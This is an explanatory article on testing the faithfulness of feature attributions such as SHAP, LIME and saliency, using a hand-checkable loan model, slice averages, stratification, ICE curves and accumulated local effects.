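# Testing whether feature attributions are faithful by slicing data on feature values

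## What a feature attribution claims and what would make it faithful

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk score. The attribution might assign most of that score to the applicant's high balance and a little to a second credit card. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing these numbers, and the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation.

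A feature attribution is faithful if it accurately describes how the model uses its inputs, regardless of how the world works. The simplest test is to split the data by a feature's values and compare the model's predictions in each slice with what the attribution implies. This is harder than it sounds, partly because people interpret the same numbers as answers to different questions.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

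Here, a model is any function that takes a row of feature values (such as age, income and number of cards) and returns a number, called its prediction. For a classifier, the prediction is usually the score or probability of one class. The function may be trained on past data or written by hand.

Take 1,000 loan applicants with two features each. C is 1 for an applicant who has a second card and 0 otherwise; H is 1 for an applicant with a high balance and 0 otherwise. Of the 400 people with a second card, 300 have a high balance. Of the 600 without one, only 60 do. The model's risk score is

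0.10 + 0.05C + 0.40H

which gives four kinds of applicant:

| Applicants | C | H | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The average score over all 1,000 is 0.264. A second card adds 0.05 to anyone's score, a high balance adds 0.40, and nothing else affects it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, so a formula this short doesn't need an attribution method. But because we know the formula, we can check a method's output against it.

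### Saliency and LIME

Gradient saliency is about the oldest of the methods still in common use, and it requires the least computation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They computed the derivative of the score for one class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel of an image. A large derivative means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. In effect, the method approximates the network near one image with a linear function and uses the slopes as attributions. For the loan model, the slopes are 0.05 for C and 0.40 for H for every applicant.

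LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also fits a straight line, but over a wider neighbourhood and without needing derivatives. It makes many altered copies of the case to be explained by switching parts of it off, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on every copy (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). LIME then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and capping the number of features the linear model may include. The coefficients are the attribution. If "off" means 0 and there is no cap, LIME on the loan model again gives 0.05 and 0.40 for an applicant with both features, because a linear fit to a linear function is exact. If the function is curved, the attribution depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user picks, and there may be no straight line that fits well.

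### SHAP, step by step

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) instead explains the gap between one applicant's score and the average applicant's. An applicant with a second card and a high balance scores 0.55, while the average applicant scores 0.264. Lundberg and Lee's method treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the gap of 0.286 among them, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort.

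SHAP needs a value for every set of features, including the empty set. The value v(S) of a set S is the model's average prediction when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the other features are filled in. Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in those other features. Interventional SHAP, also known as marginal SHAP, draws their values from the data without regard to the features in S, while conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given the features in S. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) the conditional way and used the interventional way as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the interventional definition is the right one, at least for explaining an algorithm, because changing one input to a program doesn't change the others. The loan numbers below are interventional.

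With two features there are four sets to value. For the applicant who has both:

| Features kept | What to average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | all 1,000 rows as they stand | 0.264 |
| C | every row with C set to 1: 360 rows score 0.55 and 640 score 0.15 | 0.294 |
| H | every row with H set to 1: 400 rows score 0.55 and 600 score 0.50 | 0.520 |
| C and H | the applicant's own score | 0.550 |

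Adding C first raises the value from 0.264 to 0.294, a contribution of 0.03. Adding C after H raises it from 0.520 to 0.550, which is also 0.03. H contributes 0.256 in either order, so the attributions are 0.03 for C and 0.256 for H.

The order makes no difference here because the model simply adds its two terms. Had the model instead started at 0.10 and added 0.40 only for applicants with both features, C would contribute 0.024 in first place and 0.24 in second. Shapley's rule is to take the average over all possible orders, which would come to 0.132. In general, with n features, the attribution of feature i is

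φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket on the right is what i adds when it joins S. The fraction on the left is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the loan model S is either empty or holds the one other feature, and each case has a weight of one half.

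In any ordering, the contributions are the successive changes in value from the empty set to the full set, so they add up to the difference between those two values, and so do their averages. This gives SHAP its best-known property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Here 0.03 + 0.256 = 0.286 = 0.55 − 0.264. Lundberg and Lee also give a shortcut for linear models, which is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's value minus its mean. The mean of C is 0.4 and the mean of H is 0.36, so the attributions are 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for C and 0.40 × 0.64 = 0.256 for H. An applicant without a second card gets 0.05 × (−0.4) = −0.02 for C, and one without a high balance gets 0.40 × (−0.36) = −0.144 for H.

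The sum is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that the attribution is right. If C got 0.256 and H got 0.03, they would still add up to 0.286. The rest of the theory rules out this swap. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has local accuracy and two further properties: a feature missing from the input gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

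That proof holds only after someone has chosen how to define the values v(S), and there are many ways to define them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the definitions researchers have used and finds that they "give very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Some assign credit to features that do not appear in the model. A paper or dashboard that reports only "SHAP values" therefore leaves out how v(S) was defined, which readers need to know to interpret the results.

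Exact attributions are also hard to compute. With p features there are 2^p sets to value, so the loan model needs only four averages, but a model with thirty features would need over a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general. Most software therefore either samples some of the sets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model, so its attributions may be estimates.

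### Dependence plots and partial dependence

An attribution belongs to one prediction. To see a feature's role across a whole dataset, people usually draw a dependence plot, a scatter plot with one dot per row, the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical. The SHAP software's documentation includes one for a model that predicts who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year in an old census sample, and the dots for age climb steeply between 20 and 40. In the loan example, the dependence plot for C has 600 dots at −0.02, where C = 0, and 400 dots at 0.03, where C = 1. The difference of 0.05 is C's coefficient in the formula.

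Partial dependence measures something similar without using attributions. To compute it, you set the feature to one value in every row, leave the other features as they are, and average the model's predictions, then repeat this for the next value. With C set to 0 in all 1,000 loan rows the average score is 0.244, and with C set to 1 it is 0.294, so the step is again 0.05. The 0.294 is also the value used in SHAP for the set containing only C, because in the interventional version the value of a set containing one feature is that feature's partial dependence. The two plots sit at different heights because partial dependence is on the scale of the prediction and a SHAP dependence plot is centred on zero.

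### What people want to know from a plot

Someone looking at that step of 0.05 might want to know whether the model uses the second card when it scores people, whether people with second cards default more often, or whether cancelling one of their own cards would make them more likely to repay. The first question is about the model, the second is about an association in the data, and the third is about cause and effect in the world. The plot provides direct evidence only about the model, and the loan example doesn't include any record of who repaid.

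A feature can be relevant to an outcome even if a model predicting that outcome doesn't use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey records of about 25,000 Americans. They deliberately left out body mass index, and interventional SHAP gave it an attribution of zero. That is the right attribution for this model, even though body mass index is correlated with features the model uses and a doctor would have good reasons to care about it.

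Sometimes researchers use a model only to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues also discuss researchers who fit a model to gene activity in leukaemia patients to find out which genes affect the response to a drug. Many different models would fit such data equally well, so the genes that one of them relies on are of little interest in themselves. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) distinguish "model-centric" attribution from "data-centric" attribution, which measures how informative a feature is regardless of the model used. They point out that a model can make good predictions from only some of the informative features, and that an overfitted model can rely on uninformative ones.

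A refused loan applicant is in the opposite position, since the bank's model is the obstacle. Chen and colleagues tested attributions for this use on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, set the top ones to their average values one after another, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. This is a sensible measure of whether the attribution found the features that drive the score, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would have repaid.

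This is causal in a limited sense. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* explains that forcing a feature to a value and watching the prediction is an intervention, so the relationship is causal for the model, though not necessarily for the real world. Janzing and colleagues make the same distinction formally by giving each feature two symbols, one for the property of the person and one for the number that goes into the program. Typing C = 0 into the loan model lowers the score by 0.05, but querying the model can't show whether closing the card would change the person's chance of repaying.

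### Faithful, convincing and accurate

Faithfulness is about what the model uses, and definitions in the literature mostly agree on this even where their terms differ. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) complain that different papers use one term for several properties and several terms for one. They describe faithfulness, or fidelity, as capturing "the true underlying decision-making process of the model".

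People most often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a hypothetical system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task. This system would succeed in a user study, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor user performance can test faithfulness. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge sees a prediction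 that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons that come with it.

In the loan example, a loan officer who distrusts people with several cards might find an attribution of 0.256 for the second card reasonable, even though it would be wrong by a factor of more than eight.

An attribution's faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This explanation is easy to believe because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If LIME was right, the explanation was faithful to an accurate model but implausible as an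 argument about religion. That implausibility made it valuable, because it exposed a classifier that would have failed on posts from anywhere else. An attribution can also be faithful to an inaccurate model. A model that is wrong about half its applicants still uses its inputs in some definite way, and a faithful attribution describes that use correctly.

Faithfulness is awkward to test because real data almost never include the correct attributions. A lender's records show whether a loan was repaid, but not how much of the model's score came from the second card. Gevaert and colleagues say that there is no ground truth in the form of "perfect" attribution scores. Asking experts to mark the features that ought to matter does not help, because their marks show what a good model should do. People can't supply the answer from their understanding of the model either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg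 observe, if they understood it that well they would not need the explanation.

Even when a model's formula is visible, attribution methods can give different values without any of them being wrong. For the applicant with both features, the attribution of C is 0.05 by saliency and LIME, and 0.03 by SHAP. The 0.05 is the change in the score between having a second card and not having one, while the 0.03 is the distance from an average over applicants, 40% of whom have one. Sarpong and Commey say that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions.

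Two attribution methods can give different numbers and both be right, so each number should be checked against the comparison that defines it. An interventional SHAP value computed exactly can hardly fail to match its definition. Errors arise when software samples feature sets instead of evaluating all of them, or when a reader takes the number to measure something the definition does not cover.

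That leaves indirect tests. If the attributions of C are −0.02 without a second card and 0.03 with one, and the model has no interactions, then switching C alone in any row must change the score by 0.05, which anyone who can run the model can check. Such tests seldom give a clear yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation of a complex model to fail somewhere, since it is an approximation and loses information. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. An attribution could be good enough for applicants with low balances and badly wrong for the rest, and a single verdict on the method would hide that difference.

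## Slice the data on one feature and compare the model with the attribution

Comparing slices uses only the model's predictions and attributions for existing rows, without altering any inputs. The result is often misleading when features are correlated, and for a linear model we can calculate exactly how misleading it is.

### The procedure

1. Write down what the attribution implies about the feature: whether predictions should rise or fall with it, by how much, and where the curve should flatten or turn.
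2. Take held-out data, meaning rows that played no part in training the model, and divide them by the feature's value. A yes-or-no feature gives two slices, while a numerical one has to be cut into ranges.
3. In each slice, average the model's predictions. Separately, average the feature's attributions.
4. Plot both averages against the feature and compare the curves.

Writing the expectation down first matters because, once you have seen the slices, you can easily find a reading of the attribution that fits them. For the loan model, C's attributions of −0.02 without a second card and 0.03 with one imply that the second card raises the score by 0.05.

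That step from attributions to predictions is valid only for some models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that a SHAP dependence plot describes how the prediction changes with a feature if the model is additive, that is, a sum of functions of one feature each. The loan model is additive, but the variant that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.40 only for applicants with both features is not. The variant's attributions for C are 0.132 for someone with both, 0.012 for someone with only the card, −0.14 for someone with only the high balance and −0.06 for someone with neither. They average 0.102 in the slice with a card and −0.068 in the slice without, a difference of 0.17. But switching C changes the score by 0.40 for applicants with high balances and by 0 for everyone else, so it doesn't change any applicant's score by 0.17.

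It therefore helps to look at the spread of the attributions in each slice as well as their average. If a model is additive, exact interventional SHAP gives a feature the same attribution in every row where it has the same value. If those attributions differ, the model combines the feature with others, and a single expected difference won't describe the feature's effect in every row.

Held-out rows matter most once someone has turned the attributions into a curve, because a curve judged on the rows that produced it gets credit for matching their noise. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) therefore compute explanations on training rows and judge them only on other rows. They build the curve much as in step 3, cutting a feature's range into 20 slices with about equal numbers of rows and averaging the attributions in each. This estimates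 E[φⱼ(X) | Xⱼ = v], the average attribution of feature j among rows where it has the value v. Nobody trained the loan model and its attributions are exact, so all 1,000 applicants can serve as test data.

### Average the predictions, not the outcomes

The averages should be taken over the model's scores, not the recorded outcomes, because the attribution describes the model. Suppose that 20% of applicants defaulted in both slices, with and without a second card, but the model gives those with a second card an average score of 0.45. Compared with the outcomes, any attribution that gives the card some weight would look wrong. But the outcomes would show only that the model overestimates the risk of applicants with a second card.

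Average observed outcomes and average predictions are still worth plotting side by side, as long as they are labeled separately. *Package 'effectplots'*, Mayer's (2024) manual for an R package, lists them as different statistics and notes that the difference between them shows the model's bias. A large difference is a reason to improve the model, but it isn't evidence against the attribution.

### What to compare

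Since SHAP attributions are centred on zero, you can either compare differences between slices or add the model's average prediction to the attributions.

Direction is the easiest to check but the weakest evidence, since a meaningless attribution would get it right about half the time. Comparing size is a stricter test, but both curves must be on the same scale. Many classifiers compute log odds internally and show the user probabilities, and a difference of 0.5 in log odds is not a difference of 0.5 in probability. For a numerical feature, you can also compare the curves' shape (whether both are straight, level off or jump) and their turning points, the values at which they stop falling and start to rise.

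Correlation between features can move the turning point of the sliced predictions, so matching turning points is a less reliable test of an attribution than it seems. The textbook chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* uses the model (x₁ + 1)x₂ on data where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and range from −1 to 1. In the slice where both equal v, the prediction is v² + v, which is lowest at v = −0.5. Raising x₁ alone lowers the prediction where x₂ is negative and raises it where x₂ is positive, so the effect of x₁ turns at 0. Interventional SHAP gives x₁ an attribution of v²/2 − 1/6 on these rows, which also turns at 0. Comparing the two curves would therefore count against this attribution, even though its turning point matches that of x₁'s effect.

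### The slice average

The curve of average predictions has a standard definition. For a model f and a feature Xⱼ, the slice average at the value v is

Mⱼ(v) = E[ f(X) | Xⱼ = v ]

or in words, the model's average prediction among cases where feature j equals v. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls a plot of this quantity an M plot, short for marginal plot. His basic estimate takes the n(v) rows whose value of Xⱼ lies close to v and averages over them:

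M̂ⱼ(v) = (1/n(v)) Σ f(v, the other features of row i)

Strictly, this sets the feature to exactly v in each neighbouring row before running the model. That changes nothing for a feature with only a few possible values. It usually changes little for a numerical feature in a narrow slice, and most people average the predictions they already have.

The terminology is inconsistent. Apley warns that some software uses "marginal plot" for partial dependence, and *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* calls the M plot a local-dependence profile. The M plot and partial dependence average over different rows. The partial dependence at C = 1 is 0.294, averaged over all 1,000 applicants, while the slice average is 0.45, taken over only the 400 who really have a second card.

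If the features are statistically independent, the two are equal apart from sampling error, because having a second card is then unrelated to a person's other features. In the loan data, people with a second card differ greatly from everyone else in those other features.

### Where the gap between two slices comes from

For a linear model, the difference between two slice averages splits exactly into a part that belongs to the sliced feature and a part that belongs to the others. Write the model as

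f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ

and average it over the rows where Xⱼ = v. The term for feature j becomes bⱼv, because every row in the slice has that value. Every other feature k contributes bₖ times its average in the slice, which we can call mₖ(v):

Mⱼ(v) = b₀ + bⱼv + Σ bₖmₖ(v)

where the sum runs over all features except j. Now subtract the same expression for another slice, where Xⱼ = u. The constant cancels:

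Mⱼ(v) − Mⱼ(u) = bⱼ(v − u) + Σ bₖ[ mₖ(v) − mₖ(u) ]

The term bⱼ(v − u) is the feature's own effect, which is how much the prediction changes if you move feature j from u to v and hold the other features fixed. The sum is the part of the gap due to confounding, and another feature adds to it only if the model uses that feature and its average differs between the slices. Applicants with a second card might well have longer surnames on average, but that would not add to the gap because the model has no coefficient for surname length.

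Apley compares this with omitted variable bias in regression, where leaving out a variable causes its effect to be attributed to the correlated variables that remain. The same algebra covers nonlinear additive models if you replace each bₖxₖ with a function of xₖ. For the function x₁ + x₂², the M plot of x₁ is x₁ plus the average of x₂² among rows with that value of x₁. Apley generated 200 points with x₁ and x₂ nearly equal, computed the outcome from this function without noise, and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. The M plots of the two features were almost the same, although the true effect of x₁ is linear and that of x₂ is quadratic.

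When features interact, the gap can be split between the feature's effect and confounding in more than one way. In the variant that adds 0.40 only for applicants with both features, the slice averages are 0.40 with a second card and 0.10 without, a gap of 0.30. Taking the cards away from the 400 people who have them would lower their average score by 0.30, leaving none of the gap to confounding. Giving cards to the 600 people without them would raise their average by only 0.04, leaving 0.26 to confounding. Both calculations are correct, but they describe the card's effect on different groups of people.

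### The loan model in two slices

Of the 400 applicants with a second card, 300 score 0.55 and 100 score 0.15, for an average of 0.45. Of the 600 without one, 60 score 0.50 and 540 score 0.10, for an average of 0.14. The gap between the averages is 0.31, about six times what the attribution of C implies.

The formula accounts for all of it. C's own effect is 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05. The share of people with a high balance is 0.75 in one slice and 0.10 in the other, so H contributes 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26. The average attributions show the same division:

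| | No second card | Second card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a high balance | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Average score | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Average attribution of C | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Average attribution of H | −0.104 | 0.156 | 0.26 |

The feature-by-feature differences between the two attribution rows add up to the difference in the score. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* uses this property to break down the difference in average model output between two groups, such as men and women, into one part per feature. SHAP's `group_difference` function plots this breakdown from a table of attributions and each row's group.

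As with a single prediction, a matching total is weak evidence that the attributions are faithful. If a bug swaps the two columns, the gaps are 0.26 for C and 0.05 for H, which still add up to 0.31. The swapped attribution even does better than the correct one in the raw comparison, because 0.26 is closer to 0.31 than 0.05 is.

Slicing on H instead gives averages of about 0.542 and 0.108. That gap of 0.434 is close to H's own effect of 0.40, because only 0.034 of it comes from C. Confounding distorts the comparison most for features that the model hardly uses but that vary with features it uses heavily. These are often the features people most want to check, as when a bank says that its model makes little use of some sensitive characteristic.

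### A faithful attribution can fail

Suppose the bank removes the second card from its formula, leaving 0.10 + 0.40H. The faithful attribution of C is now zero for every applicant. The slice averages are 0.40 for people with a second card and 0.14 for people without one, so a gap of 0.26 remains. Anyone who expects the gap to match the attribution would reject a correct explanation, and might accuse the bank of using a feature that isn't in its model.

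The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* makes the same point with house prices. If a model predicts prices from the number of rooms and ignores living area, its M plot for living area still rises, because larger houses have more rooms. More often, the model does use the feature and the slices exaggerate its effect. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives an example with a random forest that predicts apartment prices per square metre. The M plot for floor area is steeper than the partial dependence curve, because the number of rooms varies with floor area and adds its own effect.

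### An unfaithful attribution can pass

If C instead has a coefficient of −0.26, the model is 0.10 − 0.26C + 0.40H. The average score is then 0.10 − 0.26 + 0.30 = 0.14 among people with a second card and 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 among people without one, so the gap is zero. One group of applicants gets a negative score, but raising the constant to 0.30 would fix that without changing any gap.

An attribution of zero for C would pass this test because it matches the slices exactly, but it would be wrong, since switching C changes every applicant's score by 0.26. The faithful attributions, −0.156 with a second card and 0.104 without, would fail because they imply a drop of 0.26 that the slice averages don't show.

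An exact cancellation like this has to be arranged, but a partial one needs only two effects in opposite directions. SHAP's article on fairness measures simulates 10,000 borrowers and a model that predicts default. The simulation understates women's job histories, which raises their predicted risk. It also under-reports women's defaults, and the model learns this through a shopping score for one brand that is correlated with sex, which lowers their predicted risk. The average prediction does not differ measurably between women and men, but the average attributions show both effects. Women who have not shopped at that brand get a worse credit score than they should.

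Demographic parity difference, a measure used in algorithmic fairness, has the same problem. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn toolkit, defines it as the highest average prediction in any group minus the lowest. With two groups, that is the size of a slice gap. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) argues that the measure can indicate fairness even when a model treats the groups differently. An auditor who takes a gap of zero to mean that the model ignores a characteristic makes the same mistake as someone who accepts the attribution of zero for C.

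### What a raw comparison is good for

A match or mismatch can settle whether an attribution is faithful only if there is reason to think that the other features the model uses have the same averages in every slice. Random assignment would provide that reason. If the bank had handed out second cards by lottery and recorded balances beforehand, the gap would equal the card's own effect, apart from sampling error.

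Slice averages are also a poor substitute for attributions. For the applicant with both features, starting from the overall mean and adding how far each slice average lies above it gives 0.264 + 0.186 + 0.278 = 0.728, but the model's score is 0.55. The sum is too high because the effect of the high balance is counted in its own slice and partly again in the slice for the card. Selbæk and Hammer used slice-average curves to rebuild the predictions of four kinds of model on 13 datasets, after rescaling each curve to correct for this double counting. The average R², which is 1 for perfect reproduction, was 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP. The differences are not huge, but slice averages came last for all four kinds of model.

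The comparison is better at catching mistakes in code. With SHAP, the average prediction in any slice must equal the overall average plus the slice's average attributions, summed over all features. For applicants with a second card, that is 0.264 + 0.03 + 0.156 = 0.45. If the two sides differ by more than the software's approximation error, the likely cause is a simple mistake. The predictions may be probabilities and the attributions log odds, or the attributions may come from an older version of the model. When a model returns several columns, Mayer's package uses the last one by default, which might not be the class that the attributions explain. In a two-class model this mistake flips every curve, so a reversal in all features suggests a mistake in the code, while a reversal in one feature is just as likely to come from confounding. The sum check can't catch swapped columns, as the swap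 of C and H showed.

If the code is correct and the curves still disagree, the next step is to find out which other features differ between the slices and whether the model uses them. A table of feature averages by slice usually turns up candidates quickly. In the loan data, it would show high balances for 75% of one group and 10% of the other. The analyst would then measure how much of the 0.31 remains among applicants with the same balance.

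## Hold the other features fixed within slices

Of the 360 loan applicants with a high balance, those with a second card score 0.55 and those without one score 0.50. Among the other 640 applicants, the scores are 0.15 and 0.10. Comparing people with the same balance reduces the gap from 0.31 to 0.05, which matches the attribution of C.

The right way to make this kind of like-for-like comparison depends mostly on whether you can run the model on new inputs and how much those inputs would differ from the real data.

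### Slice on the confounder too

A stratum is a group of rows with the same or nearly the same values of the other features. You compare slices within each stratum, then take a weighted average of the gaps. In the loan model, the gap is 0.05 in both strata, so the average is 0.05 whatever the weights.

The choice of weights changes the result when features interact. In the variant that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.40 only for applicants with both features, the gap is 0.40 among people with high balances and 0 among everyone else. Weighting each stratum by its share of all applicants gives 0.36 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0 = 0.144. Weighting by its share of people with a second card gives the 0.30 calculated earlier, and weighting by its share of people without one gives the 0.04. The shares of all applicants are the right weights for a comparison with interventional SHAP, because that method fills in absent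 features from the whole dataset.

The attributions also need to be compared within strata. Among people with high balances, C's attribution is 0.132 with a second card and −0.14 without, a difference of 0.272. Among the rest it is 0.012 and −0.06, a difference of 0.072. The weighted average is 0.36 × 0.272 + 0.64 × 0.072 = 0.144, the same as for the predictions. Without strata, the difference was 0.17 for the attributions and 0.30 for the predictions, which would have counted against a correct attribution.

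With two features, this match is exact for any model. The SHAP difference at a fixed balance is always halfway between that stratum's gap and the average gap, which here is (0.40 + 0.144)/2 = 0.272. With more features, the match can fail if three or more of them interact and are correlated.

Stratifying removes all confounding only if each stratum holds fixed every other feature that the model uses and that varies with the sliced one. For a model we can at least list the candidates, since only its inputs affect its predictions. (The back-door formula in causal inference uses the same kind of weighted average, but it may require data on causes that nobody recorded.) The larger problem is having too few rows. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 strata, more than the number of loan applicants, and if everyone in a stratum has a second card, there is nobody without one to compare them to. Numerical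 features have to be cut into ranges, and some confounding remains within each range. If the bank's model used the balance in dollars, applicants with a second card might still owe more than the others in the "high" stratum.

Stratification is therefore most useful when there are only one or two important confounders, or when you have scores and attributions but no access to the model.

### Change one feature in every row

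If you can run the model, you don't need to find matching applicants. You can copy each row, change one feature, run the model again and record the change in the prediction. For C, the average change is 0.05 in the loan model and 0.144 in the variant, the same as with the strata.

For numerical features, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call this paired change a forward marginal effect, f(xⱼ + h, other features) − f(x), where h is a step the user chooses. They prefer it to the derivative because a tangent can end up far from a curved function within one step. Derivatives are even less useful for tree models, whose predictions are flat between jumps. A large step, however, is more likely to move a row to where the model had little training data.

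Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, repeat the change over a grid of values and draw one line per row, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The average of the ICE curves at each value of the feature is the partial dependence. In the centred version, you subtract each curve's value at a chosen starting point, so that all the curves begin at zero.

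Centred ICE curves show whether a feature interacts with others. If it doesn't, its ICE curves are parallel and the centred ones coincide. Partial dependence can't reveal this because it is the average of the ICE curves. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the median home price in Boston census tracts. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the centred ICE curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. When they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, age seemed to raise the predicted price in tracts with larger homes and lower it in tracts with smaller ones.

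Interactions also affect how you compare paired changes with attributions. In the variant, removing the card from the applicant with both features lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.10. C's attribution falls by 0.272 and H's by 0.128, even though the balance stayed the same, because SHAP splits the interaction effect between the two features. The two falls add up to the 0.40 drop in the score, as they should. The fall of 0.272 in C's attribution therefore isn't an error here, but it would be one if the centred ICE curves for C coincided.

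Paired changes need no matching and leave no confounding, but they assume that the altered rows are realistic inputs. *Global Effect*, a tutorial for the Python package Effector, gives an example where they aren't. In it, x₃ is almost identical to x₁, and the function contains a sine wave in x₁ whose sign and size depend on whether x₁ and x₃ are negative. In real rows with x₁ = −0.25, x₃ is also negative and the wave contributes +1. If you take a row where both are positive and change only x₁ to −0.25, the wave contributes −1. The ICE curves therefore differ because of rows that practically never occur. At x₁ = 0.25, the wave contributes about −1.67 to the partial dependence average, but it contributes nothing in real rows.

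### Accumulated local effects

Apley's method, accumulated local effects (ALE), avoids most of these unrealistic rows by moving each row no further than the edges of its own narrow slice. For a smooth model, the definition is

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the feature's lowest value up to x. The expectation is the average slope of the model among rows where feature j equals z. Integrating the slopes turns them back into a curve, and the constant gives the curve an average of zero over the data.

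In practice you estimate it with differences, so the model doesn't need to have derivatives:

1. Cut the feature's range at quantiles z₀, z₁, …, z_K, so that every slice holds about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in slice k, run the model twice, once with the feature set to the lower edge zₖ₋₁ and once with it set to the upper edge zₖ. Leave the other features alone.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences over the nₖ rows in the slice.
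4. Add up the averages from the first slice to the one that contains x.
5. Subtract the curve's mean over all rows.

Before the last step, the curve is

Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, other features of row i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features of row i) ]

where the outer sum stops at the slice containing x and the inner sum covers the rows in slice k.

Slice averages and ALE use the same rows, but slice averages compare predictions for different groups of rows, while ALE compares two predictions for each row. Take the model x₁ + x₂² and four rows where the two features are equal, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With slice edges at 0, 0.5 and 1, the slice averages are 0.40 and 1.20. Half of that 0.80 gap comes from x₂², which is larger in the second slice. For the first row, ALE sets x₁ to each edge of its slice and calculates (0.5 + 0.04) − (0 + 0.04) = 0.5. The 0.04 from x₂² appears in both predictions and cancels.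 The x₂² term cancels in the other rows too, so the curve rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, which is the correct slope for x₁. Centring then moves the curve down by 0.75. Apley relates this to paired differences elsewhere in statistics, which block out nuisance factors in the same way.

For any additive model, ALE recovers each feature's own function up to a constant, and exact interventional SHAP gives the same function minus its mean. The centred ALE curve and the SHAP dependence plot should therefore coincide, apart from error due to the finite width of the slices. This makes ALE a good check on attributions for numerical features correlated with others.

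ALE also takes little computation. It needs two predictions per row however many slices there are, while partial dependence needs one per row for every point on its grid, which is 25 times as many for a 50-point grid. SLDS LMU's *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot*, a set of lecture slides, compares the two methods' curves for humidity and temperature in a model of bike rentals, and notes that they often look alike apart from the vertical scale.

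A feature with only two values can't be divided into narrow slices, so ALE has to switch it from one value to the other, as partial dependence does. The resulting row may be unrealistic.

### What Apley's simulation found

Apley's 200-point simulation, in which slice averages mixed up the effects of the two features, also compares partial dependence with ALE. He spread the points evenly along a segment of the line x₂ = x₁ and added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both coordinates. The points scatter enough to tell the two effects apart, but large areas away from the line contain no data.

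Partial dependence did badly on the regression tree. At a small x₁, it averages the tree's predictions over every x₂ in the data, including the largest. The data had no points in the corner with small x₁ and large x₂, and the tree's predictions there were much too high, which raised the average. The opposite corner made the x₂ curve too low at small x₂. ALE came close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂.

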